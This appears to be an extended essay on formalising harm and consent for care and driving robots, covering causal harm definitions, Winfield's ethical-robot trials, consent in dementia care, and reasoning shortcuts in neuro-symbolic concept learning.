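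The default can also change what the robot does. Suppose a gentle catch holds the patient only 80% of the time and otherwise she falls. Its average value is −2, so the firm grip, at −1, is the better choice. But if the gentle catch is the default, the firm grip has a harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should maximise utility minus $\lambda$ times harm, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it avoids causing harm. The firm grip then scores −1 − 0.8$\lambda$, and the gentle catch scores −2 because an action does no harm compared with itself. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.25, the robot chooses the gentle catch, and one patient in five falls. If the default is to do nothing, neither catch counts as harmful, and the robot grips firmly whatever the value of $\lambda$.

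A $\lambda$ above 1.25 is not extreme, since Richens and colleagues tried 10 and 100 when they applied the method to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They used a model fitted to clinical trials, with "no drug" as the default. With $\lambda$ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect. The default was uncontroversial in this case, and the method found a safer dose that maximizing the average effect would have missed.

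They also prove that, under mild conditions, for any rule that scores a learning agent on its actions and their outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which the best-scoring behaviour is needlessly harmful. This means that another action would have served the person at least as well with less harm. Retraining the agent with the same scoring rule does not help. The theorem does not show how often a robot would meet such a change.

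### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility $d$, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action $x$ with outcome $o$ harms a person if two conditions hold for some alternative action $x'$ and some outcome $o'$:

$$\text{H1:}\quad u(o) < d$$

$$\text{H2:}\quad x \text{ rather than } x' \text{ causes } o \text{ rather than } o', \;\text{ and }\; u(o) < u(o')$$

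"Causes" has a technical meaning here. To test for it, one replaces $x$ with $x'$ in the causal model and sees whether $o'$ follows, but one may hold some other variables at the values they actually had. As a result, $o'$ may differ from $o''$, the outcome that $x'$ would really have led to. The harm is *strict* if a third condition also holds:

$$\text{H3:}\quad u(o) \leq u(o'')$$

(Their utilities run from 0 to 1, but the conditions use only the order of the values, so the patient's numbers can stay as they are.)

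Suppose the robot could have gripped firmly, caught her gently or done nothing, and the default utility is 0, the value of being unhurt. The bruise's utility is below the default, and gripping firmly rather than gently caused the bruise, so the robot strictly harmed her. If the default is −10, the value of the fall she was heading for, H1 fails and the robot did not harm her. In a similar case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, a rescuer pulls a drowning woman out of a river and breaks her arm. Beckers and colleagues find such a low default defensible there, because getting out alive may be all that matters to her.

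If a gentle catch was impossible and the default is 0, whether the robot harmed the patient depends on which variables the model contains. The only alternative is doing nothing, which leads to −10. If the model has a separate variable for whether she hits the floor, holding it at its actual value, "no", and removing the grip leaves her with neither a bruise nor a fall. H2 then holds, so the robot harmed her, though not strictly, because she would have been worse off without the catch. If the programmers left that variable out, then under the same definition the robot did not harm her.

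Beckers and colleagues use a model with this kind of variable for a self-driving car that meets a stationary car on a motorway. A crash is 8 seconds away, less than the 10 seconds the system's designers allow a driver to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved around the obstacle. Adding that option to the model makes the harm strict. Beckers and colleagues aim only to state exactly what the two sides disagree about.

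That is useful for a court, which can hear both sides afterwards. But the robot has to act while the patient is falling, so somebody must decide beforehand which alternatives and default it will use.

### When something else would have caused the same loss

Comparing an action with its alternative can fail as a test for harm when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In one example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone must decide whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One belongs to refugees, and the other to rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the wrong camp and kills the refugees. They are no worse off than if it had held fire, because the rebels would have killed them anyway, but the drone plainly harmed them.

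Let $B$ stand for the bombing, $R$ for the rebels being ready to attack, $K$ for the rebels killing the refugees and $D$ for the refugees' deaths:

$$K = R \land \neg B \qquad\qquad D = B \lor K$$

Changing $B$ to false makes $K$ true, so $D$ remains true, and the formula for counterfactual harm gives zero when the default action is "hold fire". The definition of Beckers and colleagues lets us hold $K$ at its actual value, false. The refugees then survive without the bombing, so the bombing caused their deaths, and it was harmful if the default is the utility of being alive. Richens and colleagues reach the same result with a second version of their formula, which counts an action's effects only along selected causal paths, in this case leaving out the path from the bombing to the rebels' attack.

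But if one applies the same step to the catch and leaves out the path from the grip to the floor, the firm catch has a harm of 1 even when the default is to do nothing. A robot therefore needs a reason to ignore the rebels but not the floor. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with identical causal models. In one, a thief steals $1 from a man just before another thief would have taken $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Because many people would call the theft a harm but not the shooting, Richens and colleagues conclude that anyone asking about harm must choose between an action's direct effect and its total effect.

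Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the person building the model too much freedom, since nobody has explained how to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which the rival definition counts too much as harm. A soldier is drowning, and his officer does not go in after him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The soldier dies either way, but if we hold fixed the first sniper's decision not to shoot, a rescue would have saved him, so the officer's inaction counts as harming him. Both objections seem right, and neither definition gives a robot the rule it would need for choosing what to hold fixed.

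### What the robot needs

A limit on contact force treats the two residents' bruises alike because it uses only a sensor reading and a threshold. Applying either causal definition requires a causal model, a utility function for the person affected and a default.

The causal model has to predict the result of something the robot did not do. Data alone cannot fully establish that result, because nobody can both catch and not catch the same patient. In a trial of the two treatments, 80% of patients would recover with each and 50% without treatment, but the trial could not show which of the patients who died would have lived untreated. Identifying them requires assumptions about how the treatments work. If the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues can still calculate an upper limit on the harm.

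Utilities vary between people, so a bruise that counts −1 for one resident might count −4 for another who takes blood thinners. Beckers and colleagues normally use the affected person's own utility but allow exceptions, such as using the parent's when asking whether not getting ice cream harms a child.

The default often depends on custom. In their example, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but the same act does not harm a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one. Likewise, a robot that doesn't bring tea at four o'clock may harm a resident who has come to rely on that tea, but merely fail to benefit one who has never had it. Neither group of researchers offers a general method for choosing the default.

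Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge, though they expect the relevant models to be small enough to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues point out that this rules out continuous quantities such as a drug dose. The force of a grip is continuous too, so programmers would have to reduce it to a few levels, such as "firm" and "gentle".

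### Winfield's ethical robots

The robot in the Robohub article, which simulates its possible next actions before choosing one, shows what can be done when the builders supply everything in advance. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explain its design with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot simulates four actions and gives each outcome a danger value, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

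| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, which causes a low-speed collision and keeps the human out of the hole.

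As in the case of the falling patient, a small injury replaces a large one. The robot can choose an action by ranking the outcomes, without deciding whether the collision is a harm. But to follow a rule that forbids harming people, it would have to judge whether each action harms someone. If the programmers counted any danger above 0 as harm, the rule would forbid all four actions, including standing still.

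The researchers tested the design with small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. Robot A had the simulator, and Robot H stood in for a human. H drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles, but it could not detect the hole, a square of 60 by 60 cm that existed only in software. Robot A's builders had programmed in the hole's location, and a motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves for A, looking 10 seconds ahead. "Harm" meant that H would enter the hole.

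On its own, A always reached its goal without entering the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path. H's obstacle avoidance turned H away, and A carried on to its goal. A succeeded in every run.

The researchers then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, gives the results of 33 runs:

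| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

In the 14 failures, A had time to save either H or H2. It set off towards one, then turned towards the other when the simulator flagged that one too, and the delay kept it from reaching either. The successes depended on small accidental differences in where and when the robots started. The researchers deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. Even an arbitrary rule, such as staying with the first robot in danger, would probably have prevented many of the failures.

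These trials are good evidence that a simple robot can compare simulated futures fast enough to act on them, but they do not show that it can recognise harm, because the researchers had replaced harm with a position on a map. In normal operation, the robots also attached no penalty to coming too close to one another, so the trials did little to test how a robot would weigh a collision against a fall. A person might also behave less predictably than H, for example by stepping round the robot or tripping over it. Writing on Robohub, Winfield quoted the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought the robot could take account of one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions, but would not necessarily choose the right action overall.

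### Which harms the robot is responsible for

Robot A treats every danger to H as a reason to intervene. Hutler and colleagues think a robot in healthcare needs a narrower duty. They start from the medical principle "do no harm", which gives more weight to causing harm than to allowing it, and note that Asimov's First Law blurs this distinction. Some of them are developing "moral-scene assessment", a technology that would first identify the potential harms in a scene and then work out which ones the robot should avoid.

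For the second step, designers have to define what Hutler and colleagues call a sphere of responsibility, which depends on the robot's task, its abilities and the situation. In the causal definitions, this sphere helps to set the default. Suppose a robot stands by while a patient falls, an outcome valued at −10. If the robot's job is to support her as she walks, the default is to catch her, and if that catch would be reliable and gentle, the harm is 10. If the robot only carries laundry and has no duty to catch anyone, the default is to do nothing and the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues distinguish in the same way between a doctor who neglects a required treatment and a passer-by who does not treat the patient.

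One source for the default is what Hutler and colleagues call the Partnership Principle. Under this principle, a person may hand a task to an autonomous robot only if she reasonably believes the robot will do it without violating her own moral and legal obligations. If a nurse walking a patient to the bathroom must catch the patient when she stumbles, a robot that takes over the task must do so too. Hutler and colleagues add that the principle may not apply where a robot cannot do significant harm.

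This comparison gives less guidance about events outside the robot's task. Hutler and colleagues suggest that their eldercare robot, which cannot prevent accidents upstairs, might still have to call the emergency services if it perceives one. They also suggest that a robot might have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object. They propose drawing on personal-injury law for such cases and having the robot pass some decisions to a person, but admit that the boundaries will be hard to draw in advance.

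They also suggest that a robot may not be responsible for harm that a competent adult risks by her own choice. Suppose a resident starts down the steep garden steps without her walking frame. Robot A's rule would make the robot block her way, because its simulation predicts a fall. To leave her alone for the right reason, the robot would have to establish that she understands the risk and has decided to take it.

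## Consent and the conditions a sensor cannot see

Consent changes what another person may do to the person who gives it. This differs from accepting a risk to oneself, as a resident does when she goes down the garden steps without her walking frame. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses the example of borrowing a car. Taking someone's car without asking violates his right to it. If he agrees, that wrong disappears, although taking the car may still be wrong for another reason, such as leaving his family stranded. Philosophers call the act *pro tanto* permissible, meaning that this particular objection no longer applies.

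Much of the work in a care home involves touching people, so a care robot might have the rule

$$\forall a\,\forall x\;\big(\mathrm{Touches}(a,x) \land \neg\,\mathrm{Consents}(x,a) \rightarrow \mathrm{Forbidden}(a)\big)$$

No sensor can establish Consents the way a force sensor can establish Touches. A robot that lifts patients out of bed might ask a woman with dementia whether it may help her up. She nods, but when it slides its arms under her back and knees, her whole body stiffens. Even if the robot perceives the nod and the stiffening perfectly, it still has to work out whether she consented to the lift when she nodded, and whether she consents now.

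### A state of mind or an act of communication

Philosophers disagree about what a person has to do to consent. Larry Alexander and Kim Ferzan defend the mental state view, on which a person consents by forming a certain attitude, such as mentally waiving her right not to be touched. Telling someone about it only reports the consent she has already given. On the behavioural view, she must also communicate that attitude, or at least try to.

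Tom Dougherty supports the behavioural view by comparing consent with promising, which requires communication. On the other side, Alexander and Ferzan compare it with abandoning property, which on their account requires only a decision. Renzo objects that both comparisons assume what they are meant to prove. Victor Tadros defends the behavioural view more directly. He argues that to consent is to try to change how another person reasons about what to do, and that nobody can try to do that without trying to communicate with that person. Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, likewise argues that nobody can complete an act of consent in the mind alone.

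Renzo replies with the example of a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from the father's car. The father cannot contact him, but he doesn't want his son to be a thief, so he silently consents. Renzo thinks the son therefore does not commit the specific wrong of theft, though he still behaves badly. Renzo admits that many people will see the case differently.

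On the mental state view, the lifting robot has to detect the patient's willingness. Her nod is only evidence of it, since she might nod without being willing or be willing without giving any sign. On the behavioural view, the robot must also establish that the nod was an answer to its question. It still has to detect willingness on the version Renzo describes, because a nod without willingness isn't consent. If the robot correctly observes no communication, it can conclude that there is no consent on the behavioural view, but not on the mental state view.

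Renzo takes a view between the two, on which full consent requires both that the patient is willing and that whoever acts is sensitive to her willingness. If a robot lifts every patient at seven regardless of how they respond, the consent of a patient who happens to be willing is "defective", and somebody still owes her an explanation or an apology. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* denies that any single thing, mental or behavioural, is the only one that plays the permission-giving role. Builders can't wait for this dispute to end, but on any of these views a robot that ignores the patient's responses is badly designed.

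### What makes consent valid

A sincere yes gives permission only if the person has the capacity to decide, knows enough about what will happen, and agrees freely. Her consent also covers only certain acts, and she can withdraw it.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, treats a person as unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. A patient's nod is good evidence only that she can communicate. The robot could explain the lift and ask her a minute later what is about to happen. If she answers "you're putting me in the chair", she has probably understood and remembered. A wrong answer might only mean that the robot explained the lift badly, and under the Act a person counts as able to understand if she can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances. It is harder to test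 whether she can weigh getting up against staying in bed.

The robot can check its complete record of what it told her to see whether it mentioned the lift, the chair and the possibility of discomfort. But it has no record of what she understood, so it may not know if she thought it was offering breakfast instead.

A robot mostly cannot observe whether someone was pressured into consenting. An impatient assistant may have told a woman ten minutes earlier that she would get no tea until she was up. The robot would know this only if it had been in the room with its microphone on. If she agrees to get up because the alternative is to lie in a wet bed, people may disagree about whether she agreed freely, even when they know everything that happened.

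The scope of consent depends on shared expectations. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) gives the example of a head waiter at an expensive restaurant who says "may I?" to a guest, and the guest holds out his arms so that the waiter can take his coat. Neither mentions a coat, yet the guest has plainly not agreed to a body search. Similarly, the patient's nod probably covers being lifted into the wheelchair but probably not being wheeled on to the bath, which may be the robot's next task.

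Consents also needs a time, because she can change her mind. It may be true at 7:00 and false at 7:01, and a robot that stores the nod as a permanent fact will miss the change.

A robot can correctly detect a person's nod even though she has not consented, because she misheard, forgot the question or was afraid to refuse. More training images of nodding would not help. Programmers who count a nod as consent are using a measurable substitute for it, as they do when they use contact force to represent harm.

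### Actual, apparent, presumed and constructive consent

Sarathy and his co-authors borrow four kinds of consent from the law of intentional torts, which covers deliberate civil wrongs such as battery. In their article, they propose research but do not test a robot.

*Actual consent* is a person's real willingness. She may express it in words, or others may infer it from her conduct, as a waiter does when a diner pushes his plate away. Indirect cues can also withhold consent until later, as when a diner covers his glass and says "not yet", or make it conditional, as when he says "only if it's the Malbec". For the lift, the robot would need the nod to reflect willingness and all the conditions of validity to be met.

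With *apparent consent*, the person isn't willing, but the other party reasonably believes that she is. For example, a nurse takes the blood pressure of a woman who has never been to a doctor and hates being touched. The law may excuse the nurse for relying on the woman's conduct and on what is customary at a doctor's office, although the touch is still a wrong. A robot can support apparent consent with evidence more easily than the other kinds, because it can observe both the nod and the home's morning routine. But the excuse depends on the information the robot has. If its log shows that this patient also nodded in answer to a nonsensical question, it is no longer reasonable to conclude that she is willing.

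*Presumed consent* applies when the actor knows that the person has not consented but reasonably believes she would if asked. It covers someone who breaks a child's arm while pushing him out of the path of a car, because of the emergency, and someone who taps a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions, because custom permits trivial contact. A robot could rely on it to carry the sleeping patient out of a burning room, but not for an ordinary lift at seven, when it has time to ask.

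Under *constructive consent*, an act is permissible even if the person objects, because a reasonable person would agree to it. For example, a police officer may keep a protesting driver in his car at the scene of an accident while others clear the road, because of the officer's role and a norm about public safety. The doctrine is rare, controversial and limited to minor impositions. A robot that used it to justify lifting a protesting woman would be applying it far beyond its usual scope.

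Sarathy and colleagues add that consent from a person who lacks capacity is no defence in tort law. If this patient cannot understand what a lift is, her nod gives the robot no defence, however accurately the robot reads it.

### What stiffening can mean

A case from a Swedish nursing home closely resembles the lifting example. *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* (Lagerlund, Thunborg and Sandborgh, 2022) describes an 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom staff moved to her wheelchair with a mobile lift. When two carers turned her from side to side to fit the sling, her whole body tensed and she cried out. The carers felt that she was struggling against them.

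She also had paratonia, a condition common in dementia in which muscles involuntarily resist when somebody else moves a limb. *Passive movement therapy in patients with moderate to severe paratonia* estimates that about 80% of a group of Dutch nursing-home patients with dementia had it. Stiffening can therefore be a refusal or a reflex in a patient who is happy to get up. Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022) say in *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* that carers often treat stiffening as a refusal. They note that a refusal may be deliberate or a reaction to being handled in a way the person does not understand.

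Apparent cooperation is no more reliable as evidence. *Muscle Tone Physiology and Abnormalities* explains that paratonia in its early stages can make a patient actively assist a movement. A patient who seems to lean into the robot's arms may be doing that by reflex too.

A robot learns little about consent from feeling a patient stiffen. In an invented example, 100 patients nod, but 10 of them don't want the lift. Nine of those 10 stiffen, and so do 45 of the 90 willing patients, because of paratonia. Only 9 of the 54 patients who stiffen, or one in six, are unwilling. The robot also gets no warning from the unwilling patient who stays limp.

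The robot might try moving her more slowly, since *Neurophysiological correlates of passive movements are speed- and type-dependent* reports that people with paratonia show more muscle activity at higher speeds. But a frightened patient would probably also relax if the robot slowed down, so the test would not distinguish reflex from fear.

Training a refusal detector would require recordings with reliable labels, and the Swedish case shows how hard those are to get. The researchers rated video recordings of the woman's transfers on several scales. She scored high for verbal and non-verbal discomfort but 0 for both pain and resistance to care, although the carers believed she was fighting them. A detector would learn a different meaning of "refusal" depending on which of these its builders used as the right answer.

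### Experiments on discomfort and refusal

Recent experiments on touch and approach mostly measure comfort, and the person usually has to tell the robot when something is wrong. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk towards 41 seated volunteers at 0.4 metres per second. Each volunteer pressed a mouse button to stop the robot when it had come as close as felt comfortable. The experiment tested four arm postures in two rooms, one twice as wide as the other. People stopped the robot about 31 to 36 cm farther away when it held its arms fully forward than when its arms were down.

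Room size affected participants' comfort ratings and their pupils, but the researchers detected no change in where participants stopped the robot. People can evidently feel less comfortable without intervening, so a robot that infers that a person doesn't mind because they haven't stopped it will sometimes be wrong.

Gao and colleagues also calculated how close the robot could come if its designers accepted a 20% chance that a person would stop it. The distance ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 metres, depending on the posture. A 20% chance may be reasonable for volunteers with an average age of 25 who can press a button to stop the robot. If a patient cannot press the button, the robot will keep approaching even when she would have stopped it.

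Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, studied contact itself. They asked 98 people, many with disabilities or limited mobility, where on the body they would accept a robot's touch, using a map of 37 regions. From the answers they set a force limit for each region $b$:

$$f^{max}(b) = 0.7 \times f^{pain}(b) \times S_r$$

Here $f^{pain}$ is the force at which contact hurts, and $S_r$ is how often people chose that region, divided by how often they chose the most popular one. If contact hurts at 100 newtons and people chose a region a tenth as often as the most popular one, the force limit there is 7 newtons. Most people may have meant that the robot should not touch them there at all, but the formula still allows a light touch.

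In the trial that followed, a robot arm gave a bed bath to eight people without visible mobility limitations, adjusting to their spoken complaints. Seven preferred it to a simpler controller. The system translates a remark such as "my stomach hurts a bit" into a body part and one of four requests: a large decrease, small decrease, small increase or large increase in force. None of these requests means "stop". After a complaint, the robot pulls back to a safe position, but then works out a better way to continue. This is sensible for learning preferences, but Sarathy and his co-authors warn against treating consent as a user preference.

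Bodily signals have not provided a clear alternative. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), older people showed a slight, statistically insignificant rise in stress while a humanoid guided them, and a small rise in skin conductance when it touched them. Walking could explain the rise in stress, and the robot's warm surface could explain the rise in skin conductance. The participants seemed more comfortable with guidance that involved more contact. A robot that treated rising skin conductance as refusal might have let go of people who wanted its support.

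*SRL Proxemics* (2026) tested wearable robotic limbs and found that participants wanted to control or confirm movements near sensitive parts of the body. When the limbs followed participants' rules, participants showed less physiological arousal than in a highly autonomous setting. This supports asking consent for each region of the body, though the participants could say what they wanted.

None of these four experiments required a robot to decide whether someone was consenting or refusing, and none tested people with advanced dementia, whose willingness may be the hardest to predict. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026), which describes robots leading exercises in dementia care, reports that willingness varied greatly from moment to moment. One participant showed resistance and agitation before the session began.

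### Asking, stopping and authorisation

The robot could ask again when the patient stiffens. LMU's *May I touch you?* (2024) gives some evidence that asking is worthwhile in itself, reporting that people find another person's touch more pleasant when they have been given a choice about it. But a second question helps only if the answer is better evidence than the first nod. The same limit applies to robots that ask a human about ambiguous labels. The other woman in the Swedish study seldom gave adequate answers to direct questions. When asked to sit down on the toilet, she might comply, do nothing or walk away. One participant in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) wanted a robot to know whether a person "likes being told or asked". A string of questions could distress someone who prefers to be told.

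A safer rule is to stop at any sign of withdrawal, so that the robot doesn't have to distinguish refusal from reflex before acting. It still has to plan how to stop, since freezing with a frightened woman in mid-air would be worse than lowering her to the bed. Human carers often do something similar. Backhouse and colleagues interviewed a care assistant who left a man in wet clothes because he would have fought any attempt to change him, and who later found him willing.

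The rule would leave some patients without care. In *Autonomy conquers all*, a nurse recalls a patient with dementia who went without a shower for months. On the invented figures above, the robot would abandon half its lifts of willing patients, and some of them would spend the morning in bed because of a muscle reflex. The rule would also fail to protect a patient who lies still because they have learned that resisting is useless.

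A robot that relies on a carer's authorisation has an input it can check, such as a signed entry in the care plan. Cardiff University describes the Mental Capacity Act as a framework for making decisions in the best interests of people who cannot make them. The Act applies decision by decision, so a patient who cannot decide about moving into a care home may still be able to decide when to get up. Relying on an authorisation therefore means assuming that someone has assessed the patient's capacity for this decision. The robot would have to take that person's word, much as Briggs's robot took its operator's word about the tower.

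Checking for authorisation also replaces the consent predicate with a different one. "The carer has authorised the lift" can be true while "the patient consents" is false, and the rule at the start of this section would still forbid the lift. To allow it, the home would have to rewrite the rule to permit touching with either consent or authorisation, and then decide how much resistance an authorisation may override. An earlier authorisation doesn't determine what it means when the patient stiffens during a later lift.

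When Backhouse and colleagues recruited people with dementia who lacked capacity to consent, they asked a relative whether the person would probably have wanted to take part, and sought the person's own assent where appropriate. A care home could use the same combination for lifting. The robot would lift a patient only if it had current authorisation and she did not resist. If she stiffened, it would lower her and call a carer who knows her.

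The carer might recognise the stiffening as the reflex she sees every morning, and she might also change how she does the lift. In the Swedish study, the first woman's discomfort decreased after her carers adapted to her needs, although this was one patient and six recorded transfers before and after the change. A robot could copy their method by moving slowly and announcing each step. If the person being lifted then stopped stiffening, the lift would be kinder, but the robot would still be unable to determine whether she had agreed to the lift or had only stopped being startled.

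## Learned concepts and world models with the wrong meaning

Pedestrians are much easier to label than consent, but a system can learn a variable called "pedestrian" without any labelled pictures of pedestrians. The variable may then stand for something else, even if the system behaves correctly throughout training.

### Training on actions alone

Marconato and colleagues describe how this happens in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. In their driving example, a neural network called the concept extractor reports pedestrians and red lights, and a rule layer applies a rule that the builders write themselves:

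$$\text{stop} \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{pedestrian} \lor \text{red light}$$

Developers often don't label the concepts, because paying people to mark every concept in every picture is expensive. Each training picture is labeled only with the correct action, and training adjusts the extractor until the rule layer produces that action.

Suppose the extractor gives a picture a probability of 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.9 for "red light". The car may go only when both are absent, so if the rule layer treats the two as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. Training raises this probability whenever "stop" is correct.

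Suppose a picture shows a pedestrian crossing the road and no red light. One extractor gives "pedestrian" 0.98 and "red light" 0. Another gives "pedestrian" 0 and "red light" 0.98. Both produce "stop" with probability 0.98, so they get the same training score, and a million more pictures like this one would not separate them. The second extractor has learned a reasoning shortcut, which means it assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts but still produces the right outputs in training.

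### Twenty-seven ways to be right

Let $g$ be the combination of concepts that is really present in a picture, $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the extractor reports, and $\beta$ the function by which the rule layer turns a combination into an action. The remapping $\alpha$ is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity, which reports every combination correctly, and

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

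With two concepts there are four combinations: neither, a red light only, a pedestrian only, and both. An extractor could report any of the four for each, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible remappings. The rule layer outputs "go" only for "neither", so a perfect extractor must report "neither" correctly. The other three combinations all lead to "stop", and the extractor can report any of those three for each of them. The number of remappings with perfect outputs is therefore

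$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

Only one of these 27 is correct. In general, if $M$ combinations lead to the same action, they multiply the count by $M^M$, so rules with more concepts produce far more shortcuts.

The count of 27 applies only if the training pictures include all four combinations. If they never show a pedestrian and a red light together, the extractor can output anything for that combination, and the count rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Under some of the nine extra remappings, the extractor outputs "neither" when both are present, so the car would drive on. More varied data would remove these nine but leave the original 26.

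The calculation also assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn any remapping and that the concepts in each picture are unambiguous. The calculation does not show how likely training is to end in a shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, measured how often this happened on two simple problems, one of them adding two handwritten digits. They gave the networks every combination of concepts and kept 30 nearly perfect models of each of three designs. Between 83% and 100% of the models had learned a shortcut on the digits, depending on the design, and all of them had on the other problem.

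### An emergency exposes the error

As long as the car uses only the original rule, a shortcut does no damage to its driving. Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts are not a problem for someone who wants only correct actions on familiar data. The trouble starts when the builders reuse the concepts. In their example, an autonomous ambulance takes over the car's extractor and adds the rule that it may cross a red light in an emergency. The ambulance must now stop only for pedestrians, so it matters which of the two concepts is true. The 27 remappings divide as follows:

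| Behaviour in an emergency | Remappings |
|---|---|
| Correct action for all four combinations | 4 |
| Needless stop at a red light, but always stops for pedestrians | 8 |
| Drives on with a pedestrian in the road for at least one combination | 15 |

One of the 15 extractors reports every pedestrian as a red light. Its record of the drive contains a red light, an emergency and a permitted crossing, so the ambulance commits a violation that its own labels cannot reveal.

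A shortcut can mislead people even before an emergency. If the car stops for a pedestrian and an engineer asks why, its explanation will be a red light that isn't there. A proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is true also doesn't show that it stops for pedestrians, if that concept is false whenever a pedestrian is present.

Moral rules are especially vulnerable to this because they tend to have exceptions. A care robot that learns from a rule to keep clear of people and hot stoves might form a concept called "person" that also includes hot stoves. If the home later allows it to touch people who need help, the robot may put its hand on a stove.

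### Concept quality on driving data

Researchers usually measure concept quality by the F1 score, which combines precision $p$ and recall $r$ into $2pr/(p+r)$ and is high only if both are high. In their 2023 analysis, Marconato and colleagues used BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam pictures with four possible actions and 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "road clear". They trained DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system whose outputs always obey the rules it is given, and then compared its concepts with human labels. These are its average F1 scores in percent:

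| What the training used | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions and a reward for varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| All of these | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score in the first row. An extractor trained only on the concept labels reached 60.3%, so some of the shortfall comes from pictures that are hard to interpret or badly labelled. For left turns, for example, annotators had often marked the necessary concepts as absent. The gap of about 21 points between 39.4% and 60.3% is a better guide to how much training on actions alone lowers the score. The system also tended to output the same combination of concepts for many different scenes that required the same action, as one would expect from a shortcut.

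A developer who chose among these four systems based on their actions would pick the second, whose concepts are much worse than those of the systems trained with labels.

Testing a changed rule is difficult with real pictures because researchers cannot rearrange the traffic in them. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) therefore generated artificial traffic scenes with the same concepts and added the emergency rule. DeepProbLog scored 80% on actions and 49% on concepts under the ordinary rules, but its action score fell to 62% under the emergency rule. The action score of Logic Tensor Networks, a system that uses degrees of truth instead of probabilities, fell from 82% to 72%.

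A low concept score did not always come with a large fall in action score. A network built on CLIP, an image model trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, scored only 43% on concepts, but its action score fell only from 90% to 81%. This network has no separate concept layer, so the researchers had to extract concepts from its internal activity after training. That procedure is noisy, and the 43% may understate what the network can distinguish.

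### Labels, extra tasks and separate inputs

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, since an extractor that must report "pedestrian" correctly cannot use that label for a red light. If every combination of concepts is labelled, only the correct remapping fits the labels. But 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, and nobody will label them all, even though many are impossible on a real road. A flexible network may fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong.

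Builders can label only a few typical examples of each concept and train the extractor to compare new pictures with them. In theory, this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if examples of each concept form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation. But a pedestrian half hidden by a van may not fall in any cluster.

Training on several tasks can replace some of the labels. A remapping must then produce the right outputs for every task, so each task can eliminate shortcuts that the others allow. If the driving system trained on both the ordinary rule and the emergency rule, only the four remappings in the table's first row would remain. Three of these are wrong because they misreport the traffic light when a pedestrian is also present, which doesn't change the output of either rule. A further task, such as recording every red light, would eliminate them.

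Marconato and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0% when it learned only to add pairs of digits, 38% when it learned only to multiply them, and 99.8% when it learned both together. The choice of tasks matters, however. In an example from their later overview, a network learns to add two digits and to tell whether the first is larger, and a shortcut still satisfies both tasks. Extra tasks also need their own correct answers, and a company that has recorded ordinary commuters will not have thousands of examples of ambulances crossing red lights.

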